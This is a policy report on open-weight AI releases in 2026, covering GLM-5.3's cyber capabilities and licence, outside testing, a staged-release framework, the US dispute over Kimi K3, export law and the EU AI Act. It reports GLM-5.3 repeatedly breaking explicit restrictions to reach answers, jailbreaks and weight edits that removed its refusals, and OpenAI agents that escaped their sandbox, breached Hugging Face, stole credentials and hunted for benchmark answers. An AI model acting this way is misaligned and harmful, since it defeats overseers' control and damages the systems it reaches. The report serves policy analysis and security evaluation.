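GLM-5.3 found flaws about as well as the closed models but was much worse at exploiting them. Still, it improved on GLM-5.2 most in exploitation, which matters more to attackers than to defenders, because defenders need to repair the flaws they find and seldom need a complete attack.

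### A security review for the largest hosts

GLM-5.3-Flash has the ordinary MIT licence, with no limits on use. The larger model, GLM-5.3, has its own licence, which resembles MIT and lets people use, copy, change, fine-tune, share and sell it. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, describes the one important exception, which applies to companies that sell access to models, letting customers run or fine-tune them with real control over the inputs and settings. If such a company and its affiliates together take in more than $10 billion over 12 consecutive months, it must pass a security review by Z.ai before using GLM-5.3 commercially. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to carry it out.

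The threshold is 500 times the one in Kimi K3's clause for such companies, so Z.ai's clause applies only to very large ones, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

A large cloud company can offer a model to a huge number of customers who could not run it themselves. Z.ai could use the review to require the company to screen requests, watch for misuse and close abusive accounts. These contract terms would restore some of the controls that a developer loses when it publishes a model's weights.

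The largest cloud companies probably have most of these controls already. Small hosts are more likely to lack them, but the clause does not cover small hosts. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* describes a company, Abliteration, that offers a version of GLM-5.3 with the refusals removed. The company still chooses to block text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. Z.ai has no right under the clause to review Abliteration unless it belongs to a group with more than $10 billion in revenue.

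The clause also doesn't cover people who run GLM-5.3 on their own machines, and it probably doesn't cover cloud companies that only rent out computers, so a customer could load the weights onto rented machines without review. At best, the clause reduces casual misuse through a few very large services. It also gives Z.ai, which sells its own access to the model, some power over its biggest potential competitors.

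### How capable the outside testers found it

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, published its assessment on 17 September. It found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model so far for cybersecurity tasks and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American models, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. In CAISI's July assessment, GLM-5.2 had also matched a closed model four months older, so the gap had barely changed, but both the open models and the leading closed ones had become much more dangerous.

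Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had offered only to trusted defenders because of its hacking ability. The researchers worked in isolated environments and attacked no live systems.

*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, which uses flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Mythos Preview managed 56. A gap of six could easily be chance, so the two were about equal on this test.

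Anthropic and Z.ai scored the same benchmark differently. Anthropic counted only complete attacks, and its result was 50 in 410, or 12 per cent. Z.ai reported 54.4 per cent, but it gave credit for the steps towards an attack that the model achieved.

Anthropic also gave the models 100 randomly chosen tasks from its own benchmark that required them to take full control of what a program does next. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 per cent and Mythos in 6 per cent. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored zero. The numbers are very small, but they are the clearest sign that GLM-5.3 could do something that other open-weight models could not.

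Researchers then used GLM-5.3 to look for unreported flaws. In one session, it found several in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read any file on the computer of someone who visited a malicious page. In a separate test, GLM-5.3-Flash used public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known flaw to build a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of the model's work. It cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices, which is cheap enough to endanger anyone who is slow to install updates.

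In October, Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, published a report on a longer kind of attack. Its 13 scenarios draw on real incidents and require a model to break into a simulated network, move between machines and retrieve particular data. Each stage depends on the one before. GLM-5.3 completed three scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*.

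Closed models did much better. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate test, and Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* mentions another result of 12 out of 12. The sets of scenarios differed, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is too wide for that alone to explain. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at writing single exploits but was far behind newer models at running an operation from start to finish.

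Irregular also planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to locate them. In about 80 per cent of the successful attempts Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code. This broke no rule in that test, but comparing a program with a remembered version is easier than discovering a flaw in unfamiliar software, so high scores for finding flaws may overstate the model's ability. CyberGym uses known flaws in real software, so memory may have helped there too. Z.ai restricted the model's internet access during its tests, which prevents the model from looking up answers but not from remembering them.

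In another set of tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory. The model repeatedly did so anyway, and reached the right answers that way. A company that uses the model to defend its network therefore needs to check whether it follows restrictions as well as whether it gets results.

### How well the safeguards held

GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks. But when Anthropic's testers at first made harmful requests in the ordinary way, the released model refused about as often as Anthropic's own models did, according to Tom's Hardware. Irregular's tasks may have looked more like legitimate security exercises.

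Using methods they described as simple, Fasano and colleagues got past the refusals in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, depending on the method. The same methods failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

Anthropic also spent about $4,400 altering the weights to remove refusals. The altered GLM-5.3 refused 6 per cent of harmful requests and the altered Flash model 14 per cent, Tom's Hardware reports, and the larger model could still do most of its normal work. That is more than twenty times what researchers paid to do much the same to Llama 2 in 2023, but a criminal group could easily afford it.

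Anthropic sells closed models, so it gains if customers and governments come to think open ones are dangerous. Tom's Hardware adds that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. This conflict of interest casts less doubt on the exploit counts than on the rest of the report, because CAISI and Irregular also ranked GLM-5.3 above other open-weight models. Anthropic also had little commercial reason to show a free model matching Mythos Preview. CAISI sells no products, but it belongs to a government that sees China as a rival in AI.

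Anthropic's interest matters more to its conclusion that the weak safeguards significantly increase what attackers can do. No benchmark measures that increase, which depends on who the attackers are, what else they could use and how quickly defenders respond. The comparison with Claude also partly compares two ways of releasing a model, since only a developer that keeps its model closed can keep its screening in place.

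### The cost of running it and the benefit to defenders

GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights. The full files take up about 1,508 gigabytes, and the most compressed version needs 217 gigabytes but is markedly worse. Cornelißen calculates that a Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes of memory, which costs a little over €10,000, could just about load a medium-quality version. He argues that the release helps attackers less than the headlines suggest, because anyone who can afford that computer could also have paid $20 for access to a commercial model.

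The point about price is fair, but an attacker who pays for the hardware also gets privacy, which a commercial account doesn't offer. GLM-5.3 is too large for home computers, but not every attacker needs their own hardware, because hosts such as Abliteration run altered copies for their customers.

Z.ai also used its models to look for flaws in widely used software so that the people responsible could fix them. It worked with Tsinghua and Nankai universities and with Chinese security companies, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). They found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects. Some were in operating systems and browser engines, and a few were about 40 years old.

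Accounts differ on how serious the flaws were. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) describes 1,097 of them as medium to high in severity, while Axios says more than 1,000 were critical or high. Axios also credits Z.ai's GLM models in general with finding the flaws, so GLM-5.3 may not have found all of them.

Four days after the announcement, Z.ai had made only 53 of the flaws public and was keeping the other 2,383 confidential, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Security researchers normally keep a flaw confidential until the software's maintainers have had time to fix it. But Z.ai published the weights ten days later, and from then on anyone could use the same model to search the same software for flaws. Two weeks is very little time to repair more than two thousand flaws in 269 projects, many of which probably depend on volunteers, though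 it may be long enough to test a model.

Anthropic gave defenders much longer. The trusted organisations that could use Mythos Preview had it for more than four months before GLM-5.3's weights came out, and they found more than 10,000 flaws with it. Defenders outside the programme had to wait until they could get a comparable model.

Open weights are most useful to people whom commercial providers have left out. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents. According to Cornelißen, a commercial model refused that same week in August to analyse a flaw in an open-source programmer's own software. GLM-5.3 gives such people a much stronger tool that no provider can withdraw. Z.ai also started a programme that lets maintainers of open-source software scan their code with a GLM model.

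Whether defenders or attackers gain more therefore depends largely on how quickly defenders fix flaws. A well-staffed software company that runs GLM-5.3 on its own code every week is probably safer than before, but an organisation that is slow to fix flaws now faces attackers with a better tool.

### The framework Z.ai helped to write

In November 2026 Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which sets out general rules for releases of this kind. Three of its eight contributors work at Z.ai, and it uses GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. The framework applies only to open-weight models whose dangerous abilities approach those of the best closed models.

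The framework distinguishes four kinds of actor who might misuse a model:

- ordinary users, who leave the weights alone and depend on tools that others have made;
- skilled developers, who can fine-tune or edit a model on a single machine;
- professional teams, who can retrain it fully and build agents with it;
- well-resourced actors, whose money, data, computing and expertise are comparable to the developer's own.

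The developer of a closed model can admit some of these people and exclude others, but publishing a model's weights makes them available to all four groups. A professional team can also help ordinary users by removing the safeguards and publishing a copy for them to run. Anthropic's $4,400 cost figure therefore applies to the team but not to people who later use its copy.

For this reason the framework sets lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones. An ability may be tolerable in a closed model, where account checks and monitoring reduce the risk, but too dangerous to release in an open-weight model. The developer should judge an open-weight model by the most a well-resourced actor could make it do through fine-tuning, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

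The developer must judge how much lower the thresholds should be. It weighs the settings in which people will use the model, the actors who might misuse it and its worst-case capabilities against society's ability to withstand the harm. The same model can therefore be acceptable in a country that repairs its software quickly but not in one that repairs it slowly. This makes sense as a description of risk, but it is awkward as a rule for publishing weights, because the developer makes a single decision that applies to all countries.

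The result of the assessment puts the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | The risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even from copies that others have altered for harm | Publishes the weights, with documentation and basic safety practices |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with protective measures by the developer and hosting platforms | Releases in stages, limits access to approved users, or offers the model as a service while it evaluates a release of the weights |
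| Red | Unacceptable, because the model crosses a fixed limit for a particular danger | Suspends or postpones the release |

### Which zone GLM-5.3 belongs in

The framework does not assign GLM-5.3 to a zone. Z.ai treated it as a yellow model for two weeks, with vetted partners and access through a service, and then published the weights as though the model were green.

A green rating is hard to justify by the safeguards. The framework requires the risk to be acceptable even from altered copies, and the copy Anthropic altered kept most of its ability and almost never refused. Someone with $4,400 could undo whatever Z.ai did to strengthen the refusals during those two weeks. Cornelißen thinks outsiders can't judge what the delay achieved.

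A defender of the release would have to argue that GLM-5.3 is acceptable with no safeguards at all, and there is a reasonable case for this. The model failed to complete ten of Irregular's 13 scenarios, trailed the American leaders by some months, and is expensive to run well. It also helps people who can't get the best closed models. But it matched Mythos Preview at building browser exploits, and Anthropic had considered Mythos too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. Yellow therefore seems the better fit, at least until the maintainers of the affected software had repaired most of the flaws Z.ai's partners had found.

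The timing of the tests made it harder to judge the model independently. CAISI, Anthropic and Irregular all published their results after the weights were released, and Z.ai chose the partners who tested the model beforehand. If an outside tester had discovered a red-zone danger in September, Z.ai could not have recalled the model. According to the framework, only hosting platforms and others in the wider community could still respond in such a case.

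Under the framework, testing should depend on how a model compares with the best closed models. This rule is also hard to apply to GLM-5.3, which was slightly better than those models at finding flaws but far worse at exploiting them. The framework has no method for choosing between such results, so a developer could pick the comparison that requires less testing.

It leaves out the risk of a model escaping its operators' control, citing a lack of substantial evidence that open release makes this worse. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly broke explicit restrictions, which is not evidence of escape. But the developer of a closed model who notices such behaviour can change the model for every customer, while the owners of thousands of downloaded copies each have to deal with it themselves.

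The framework also recommends that companies which adapt, host or build on a model set up their own safety procedures, because the original developer's do not cover them. But it acknowledges that nobody has settled who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model to cause harm. If a criminal used Abliteration's version of GLM-5.3 to attack a hospital, the framework does not settle whether only the criminal would be responsible, or also the company that removed the refusals and ran the model, or Z.ai as well.

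### Other ways to release a model in stages

Two weeks before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the American company Thinking Machines Lab had already proposed opening access gradually, in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. The framework cites this proposal, along with earlier advice from AISI, in support of staged release, which lets developers and defenders watch how people adopt a model at each step. If they see serious misuse while the model is still only a service, the developer can stop before publishing the weights.

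What they can observe depends on who has access. Vetted partners are unlikely to misuse a model, so giving them two weeks with it reveals a good deal about its abilities but very little about how criminals would use it. Offering the model as an ordinary public service for a period would reveal more, but would expose the public to more risk. Even then, some misuse would go unseen, because a careful attacker would wait until the weights were released.

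Under some proposals, approved researchers would get the weights before anyone else. They could then test the model more thoroughly than through a hosted service, but the weights may leak, as the first Llama's did. Z.ai's partners worked with GLM-5.3 in controlled environments, where a leak is less likely.

OpenAI and Anthropic have gone further, requiring organisations to register before using their models that are best at exploiting flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this permanent restriction with Z.ai's temporary one. Registration keeps the developer's controls in place for as long as the model is in use. But it also lets a company decide which defenders may have the best tools, and a small foreign software project may never get approval.

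A developer that intends to publish a model's weights could make the release depend on results instead of a date. For example, it might wait until outside testers have examined an altered copy and maintainers have repaired most of the serious flaws that the model found. According to the framework, Z.ai published GLM-5.3 only when its safety evaluations and preparations were complete. But before those evaluations finished, Z.ai had announced a delay of about two weeks, and it released the weights on the fourteenth day. Unless Z.ai publishes the conditions that GLM-5.3 had to meet, outsiders cannot tell whether any test result would have delayed the release further.

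## Kimi K3 and the American dispute over open weights

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, advised the government against restricting open weights. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* compares three policies: restricting the weights of the most capable models, monitoring those models closely while preparing to respond, or accepting openness. The agency recommended monitoring, with officials collecting and evaluating evidence of particular risks, acting on what they found, and keeping the option of restricting some classes of model later. NTIA (2024) limited its advice against restrictions to the systems that existed at the time.

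Two years later some officials were considering restrictions after all, because of a Chinese model that came close to the best American ones.

### How Kimi K3 prompted talk of a ban

Moonshot AI opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the model rattled Silicon Valley by approaching the performance of the leading American models at a fraction of the cost. According to the trade site PPC Land, reports had emerged by about 20 July that parts of the Trump administration were weighing restrictions on Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Lawfare, a site on law and national security, mentions another idea, making companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

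Officials presented the measures as retaliation for distillation, the practice of training one model on the output of another, according to Tech Policy Press. American companies accuse Chinese developers of distilling their closed models on an industrial scale. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that in September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cyber defence agency, CISA, linked six Chinese companies, including Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, to such campaigns.

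The complaint was mostly about how Moonshot AI had made its model. The government's own evidence of the model's danger, published on 23 July, was fairly mild. UK AISI and CAISI scored Kimi K3 at 32 per cent on ExploitBench, which gives credit for partial attacks on 41 browser flaws. That was somewhat above GLM-5.2. But Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the most capable closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Kimi K3 had succeeded once in ten attempts on the simulated company network, compared with six and seven times for the two best closed models.

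These scores probably understate how useful Kimi K3 is to a criminal compared with closed models. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, which an ordinary customer cannot do, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The estimate of its overall hacking ability is also based only on the browser test. Still, the assessment gave little reason to treat Kimi K3 as an emergency.

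### The industry letter

On 24 July a group of companies published an open letter against restrictions, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The version on Nvidia's website has 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. PPC Land reported 77 when it covered Anthropic's reply of 27 July, and Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reported 235 on 2 August. Google and OpenAI initially abstained but signed over the first weekend. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) notes that this left Anthropic as the only leading American laboratory that had declined to sign.

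Much of the letter is about economics. The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own, and let customers keep control of their data and change suppliers. They want the United States to produce more open models itself. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power and to invest in shared training data and tests. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, so it gains when thousands of organisations run their own.

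An article in Just Security adds a foreign-policy argument for American open models. Most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to train an advanced model, and many can't afford to rely on closed ones. They will adapt whatever open models are available, so if the United States shut down its open models, they would probably use Chinese ones.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, makes an economic case against open weights. He calls them "inherently decelerationist" because free models discourage companies from investing in better ones, and he expects that if open models dominate, the state will end up supplying AI as public infrastructure. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) rejects both claims and recommends a mix of open and closed models. Ball's worry has some basis, since somebody has to pay for training. In a November report on Chinese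 models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China found that leading Chinese developers were making heavy losses while receiving help from state investment funds and subsidised computing. A private American company would find it hard to give models away on those terms for long.

### Concentration of power

The signatories also warn that relying on a few closed models makes a critical technology dependent on a few providers, any of which can fail or be breached. Customers of one such provider had lost access to two models six weeks earlier. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide, according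 to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). A company that had built its product on a downloaded model would still have been able to use it.

Open weights give users control over existing models, but most users still can't train the next one. An American company that moves from a closed American model to Kimi K3 still depends on Moonshot AI for improvements. Moonshot AI's licence already requires large companies that sell access to Kimi K3 to reach an agreement with it first, and the House Homeland Security Committee cites reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Nobody can take back a copy that a company already has, but it may be well behind competing models within a year or so.

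### Anthropic's reply

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in a reply published on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for military superiority or to repress its own people. This danger is the same whether or not the government publishes the weights, and the worst model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese army and security services. His second fear is that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open-weight models from any country may be riskier in this respect, because their developers can't monitor or withdraw them. But banning American businesses from using them wouldn't help, since legitimate businesses are unlikely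 to carry out such attacks.

He proposed three measures instead:

- keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, and stopping the smuggling of chips;
- deterring industrial-scale distillation, which he thinks can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones;
- mandatory safety tests, before release, for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

The two sides disagree less about distillation than their quarrel suggested. The letter's signatories defend distillation as a common technique, but they accept that unlawfully extracting value from closed models is a legitimate concern. Like Amodei, they want targeted legal and commercial measures against it. The letter does not mention chip exports, on which Nvidia and Anthropic have directly opposed interests.

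The signatories and Amodei disagree most about defence. The signatories believe open models make AI safer because more people can find weaknesses and develop safeguards, and because defenders need tools as good as the attackers'. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while making and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case. Software can often be repaired in days, so the signatories' argument is stronger for hacking than for disease.

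Amodei's third proposal would be hard to apply to a model like Kimi K3. An American law could not force Moonshot AI, which is based in Beijing, to submit a model for testing. Congress could forbid American companies to host or use an untested model, but that ban would fall on the same businesses that Amodei considers the wrong target. He acknowledges that testing has to be global to work and must include China, which he thinks is possible because China also has reason to fear biological weapons made with AI. The Tech Policy Press article takes a similar position, calling a ban a terrible idea but arguing that open models should not be exempt from requirements to reduce risk.

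Critics of Anthropic, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused the company of using safety to protect its business. All three of its proposals would hinder its competitors, particularly the Chinese ones. But Amodei opposed a ban on Chinese open weights, which he acknowledged would have helped Anthropic's sales more directly than any of the three.

### The Hugging Face breach

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that same month gave both sides evidence about defence. Between 9 and 13 July, the agents got into the company's servers through a malicious dataset, took passwords and other credentials, and spread to several internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the agents' actions with closed models, but the real attack commands in it set off the models' safeguards. They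 then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

This supports the signatories' claim that defenders need open models. It also supports their point about control, because none of the stolen credentials in the log had to leave Hugging Face's network.

Hugging Face added that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. A closed developer could solve part of the problem by approving investigators in advance and giving them a version that doesn't refuse their requests. That would help only those who had registered before an attack, and they would still have to send their data to an outside company. Hugging Face had the hardware and skill to run a very large model at short notice. It advises others to choose and test a model before they need it, but many small organisations could not afford to do that with a model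 the size of GLM-5.2.

The attackers were closed models. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that they included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, which it had been testing. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) describes how they escaped from their isolated environment through an unknown flaw in another company's software and searched for the answers to ExploitGym, the benchmark they were taking. Forlini cites a Reuters report that OpenAI discovered its models' role only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. As the letter's signatories would have predicted, keeping the models closed had not made them safe. But OpenAI could deactivate and encrypt the prototype afterwards, which no developer can do with a model it has published.

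One breach cannot settle whether open models help defenders more than attackers, and in another case an open model reportedly helped the attacker. In late September and early October, hackers breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China, powered by a DeepSeek model. A ban on American companies using Chinese models would have prevented Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2 without affecting whoever attacked the South Korean banks.

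The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) pointed out that Hugging Face, an American company attacked by American models, had relied on a Chinese model to investigate. The company could have tried an American open-weight model, but the House committees concluded that none yet offered comparable performance at a comparable price.

### Why export law does not reach published weights

No federal rule prevents an American developer from publishing weights, or an American company from downloading Kimi K3, changing it and selling a product built on it. Officials who wanted to change this first looked to export law, which is poorly suited to the task.

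The main American export rules, the Export Administration Regulations, cover software and technical information as well as goods. But they exclude almost everything already "published", meaning that the public can obtain it and pass it on without restriction. Weights that anyone can download normally count as published. The Biden administration kept this exclusion in its first attempt to control the export of weights, a rule issued on 13 January 2025. The rule applied to certain closed models but not to models with public weights, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

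The reason for this is practical, though it looks backwards to put less control on a model that everyone can have than on one that hardly anyone can. An export licence requires the seller to find out who the buyer is and what the product is for, and nobody does that for a public download. If the law required developers to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, the model would no longer be open. Another article in Just Security makes this objection and adds that such checks would do little about misuse within the United States.

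Kimi K3 is even harder for the United States to restrict because it comes from China. Export rules apply to what leaves the United States or passes to foreigners, but an American company that downloads the model is importing it. Sanctions could cover imports, but most sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which exempts "informational materials". A company could argue that this exemption covers model weights.

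The Commerce Department's Entity List has the same limitation. It names foreign companies, including Z.ai, that nobody may supply with American technology without a licence. This makes it harder for Z.ai to buy chips, but Americans can still download GLM-5.3 because the list only restricts what people supply to the company.

### Controls on chips, computing and services

The government has more power over what a developer needs to train a model. Khawam argues that export controls can still work, but only if they apply to those inputs, before the weights are public.

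Advanced chips are the most important of these, and Chinese companies had got round the limits on buying them by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November 2026 to stop this, and it took effect three days later. Kasanmascheff (2026) explains in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that certain shipments of chips now need a licence if they are going to an overseas data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China. An operator that already has the chips can also need a licence to start using them for such a customer.

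*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the department added Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, and six other South-East Asian companies to the Entity List on 23 November. Megaspeed had been accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

Congress may go further in its annual defence bill. In early December, negotiators from both chambers agreed to include three measures on chips, as Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports:

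- the AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and has provisions to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely;
- the Chip Security Act would require a way to track chips sent abroad;
- the Match Act would tighten limits on chipmaking equipment.

Both chambers still have to pass the bill. None of the three measures, as Eastland describes them, would restrict publishing or using open weights. If the measures work, they will affect the models that Chinese developers train next, not Kimi K3, which is already on other people's computers.

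The government can also act against services. Its June directive to Anthropic cut off access to two closed models within hours or days, though it is debatable whether letting a foreigner use a model on an American server counts as an export. The government could put similar pressure on American companies that host Kimi K3, because they have addresses, customers and assets in the United States. Such pressure would not affect private copies of the model.

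### Who may not use Chinese models

The government can restrict the use of a model more easily than its publication, at least for its own staff and suppliers. Almost all the existing bans apply to DeepSeek.

| Who | What the ban covers | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Federal civilian agencies | DeepSeek's products and other companies' products built with its technology | Homeland Security order of 24 July 2026 |
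| Contractors of those agencies | The same products, when supplied to the government or used in its work | The same order, through clauses in their contracts |
| Commerce Department and Navy | DeepSeek on government devices | Each department's earlier rules |
| State government staff in New York, Tennessee and Virginia | DeepSeek, with rules that differ by state | State restrictions |
| Other companies and individuals | No federal ban | |

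The Department of Homeland Security did not publish its order until October. The order excludes national security systems, which come under separate authorities, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). Agencies can ask for exceptions. Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) says that contractors whose agreements contain the relevant clauses must make reasonable inquiries about whether they or their subcontractors have used DeepSeek, and report any use they find within three business days.

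Most of the department's reasons apply to DeepSeek's own app and website. The department pointed out that DeepSeek collects personal information from its users and stores data in China, where the government can demand it, and cited research that found serious flaws in the company's iPhone app. None of these problems arises when an agency runs downloaded weights on its own computers. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* notes that some of the privacy concerns could apply to American models too. The department's only reason that clearly applies to a private copy is that the models themselves might contain malware or other weaknesses.

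Yet the order covers products that other companies have built with DeepSeek's technology, so a contractor may have to trace the origins of a model that an American supplier has renamed. This could be difficult because the pages for modified models often omit the terms of the models they are based on. The order does not name Moonshot AI or Z.ai, so a civilian agency may still use Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 unless its own rules forbid it, even though GLM-5.3 is a much better hacking tool than the DeepSeek models of the time.

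### The House chairmen's proposals

Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the two House committees, want to extend these bans to all models developed in China. Their report of 20 November followed a seven-month investigation and makes 12 recommendations. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the main prohibitions would keep Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions of critical infrastructure, and would bar the use of federal cybersecurity grants to buy them. Private companies outside these areas could continue to use the models.

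The committees asked Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, why they had chosen Chinese models. All three mentioned performance, cost, speed and flexibility, according to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support and said closed models offered limited flexibility. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token when companies pay for them through a service. In August 2026, 60 per cent of American traffic on OpenRouter, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. That figure excludes use on private machines.

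The chairmen compare this with Huawei and ZTE, Chinese makers of telephone equipment. Congress was warned about their products in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying them because they were cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace the equipment. The House Homeland Security Committee considers models harder to deal with, because companies can copy them, rename them and build them into other products. This does make models harder to find, but replacing them should usually be cheaper, since a company can change its model without sending workers to phone masts. The committees say the change can still take months.

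Uren finds the report vague about the danger. The committees warn that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary tests don't detect, but he points out that this could be true of any AI system. DoorDash already treats its models' output as untrusted and checks the model files for tampering. He thinks economic dependence is the greater risk, and that the best proposal is to build an American alternative. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* describes this as a national initiative that would combine public computing power, shared testing facilities, and lawful access to the leading American models for training. It resembles what the signatories of the industry letter asked for in July. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported in September that Congress was already considering a bill to promote American open models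 and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

The recommendations have no legal force, and both men will lose their chairmanships in January, when Democrats take control of the House. But the investigation may already have affected the companies. Cursor told the committees that it planned to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk". It also had a commercial reason to switch, because SpaceX, which develops its own Grok models, had bought it in August.

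## The EU AI Act: exemptions for open models and the point at which a modifier becomes a provider

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers who release open-weight models, including developers outside the EU, whereas American restrictions mostly concern who may use the models. The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

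### Who has duties under the Act

The Act distinguishes a model from the finished product built with it, which it calls an AI system, and each has its own provider. A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, such as writing, translating and programming. Its provider is the person or company that develops it, or has it developed, and supplies it on the EU market under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses the AI system in their work. If a French software company builds a recruitment tool on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and sells it to a bank, Z.ai is the provider of the model, the software company is the provider of the system, and the bank is the deployer. Mondaq's *AI Act Beyond The EU* lists six categories of business with duties under the Act, including importers and distributors.

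The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how officials will apply these terms. A developer that uploads a model to a public site as part of a commercial activity is supplying it, even if the model is free. The developer, not the site hosting the files, is then the provider. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech does not count, however much computing its training took. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

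### What a model provider owes

Some of a model provider's duties depend on whether it released the model under a free and open-source licence and whether the model has "systemic risk", the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Free and open-source model without systemic risk | Model with systemic risk, under any licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
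| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure | No | No | Yes |

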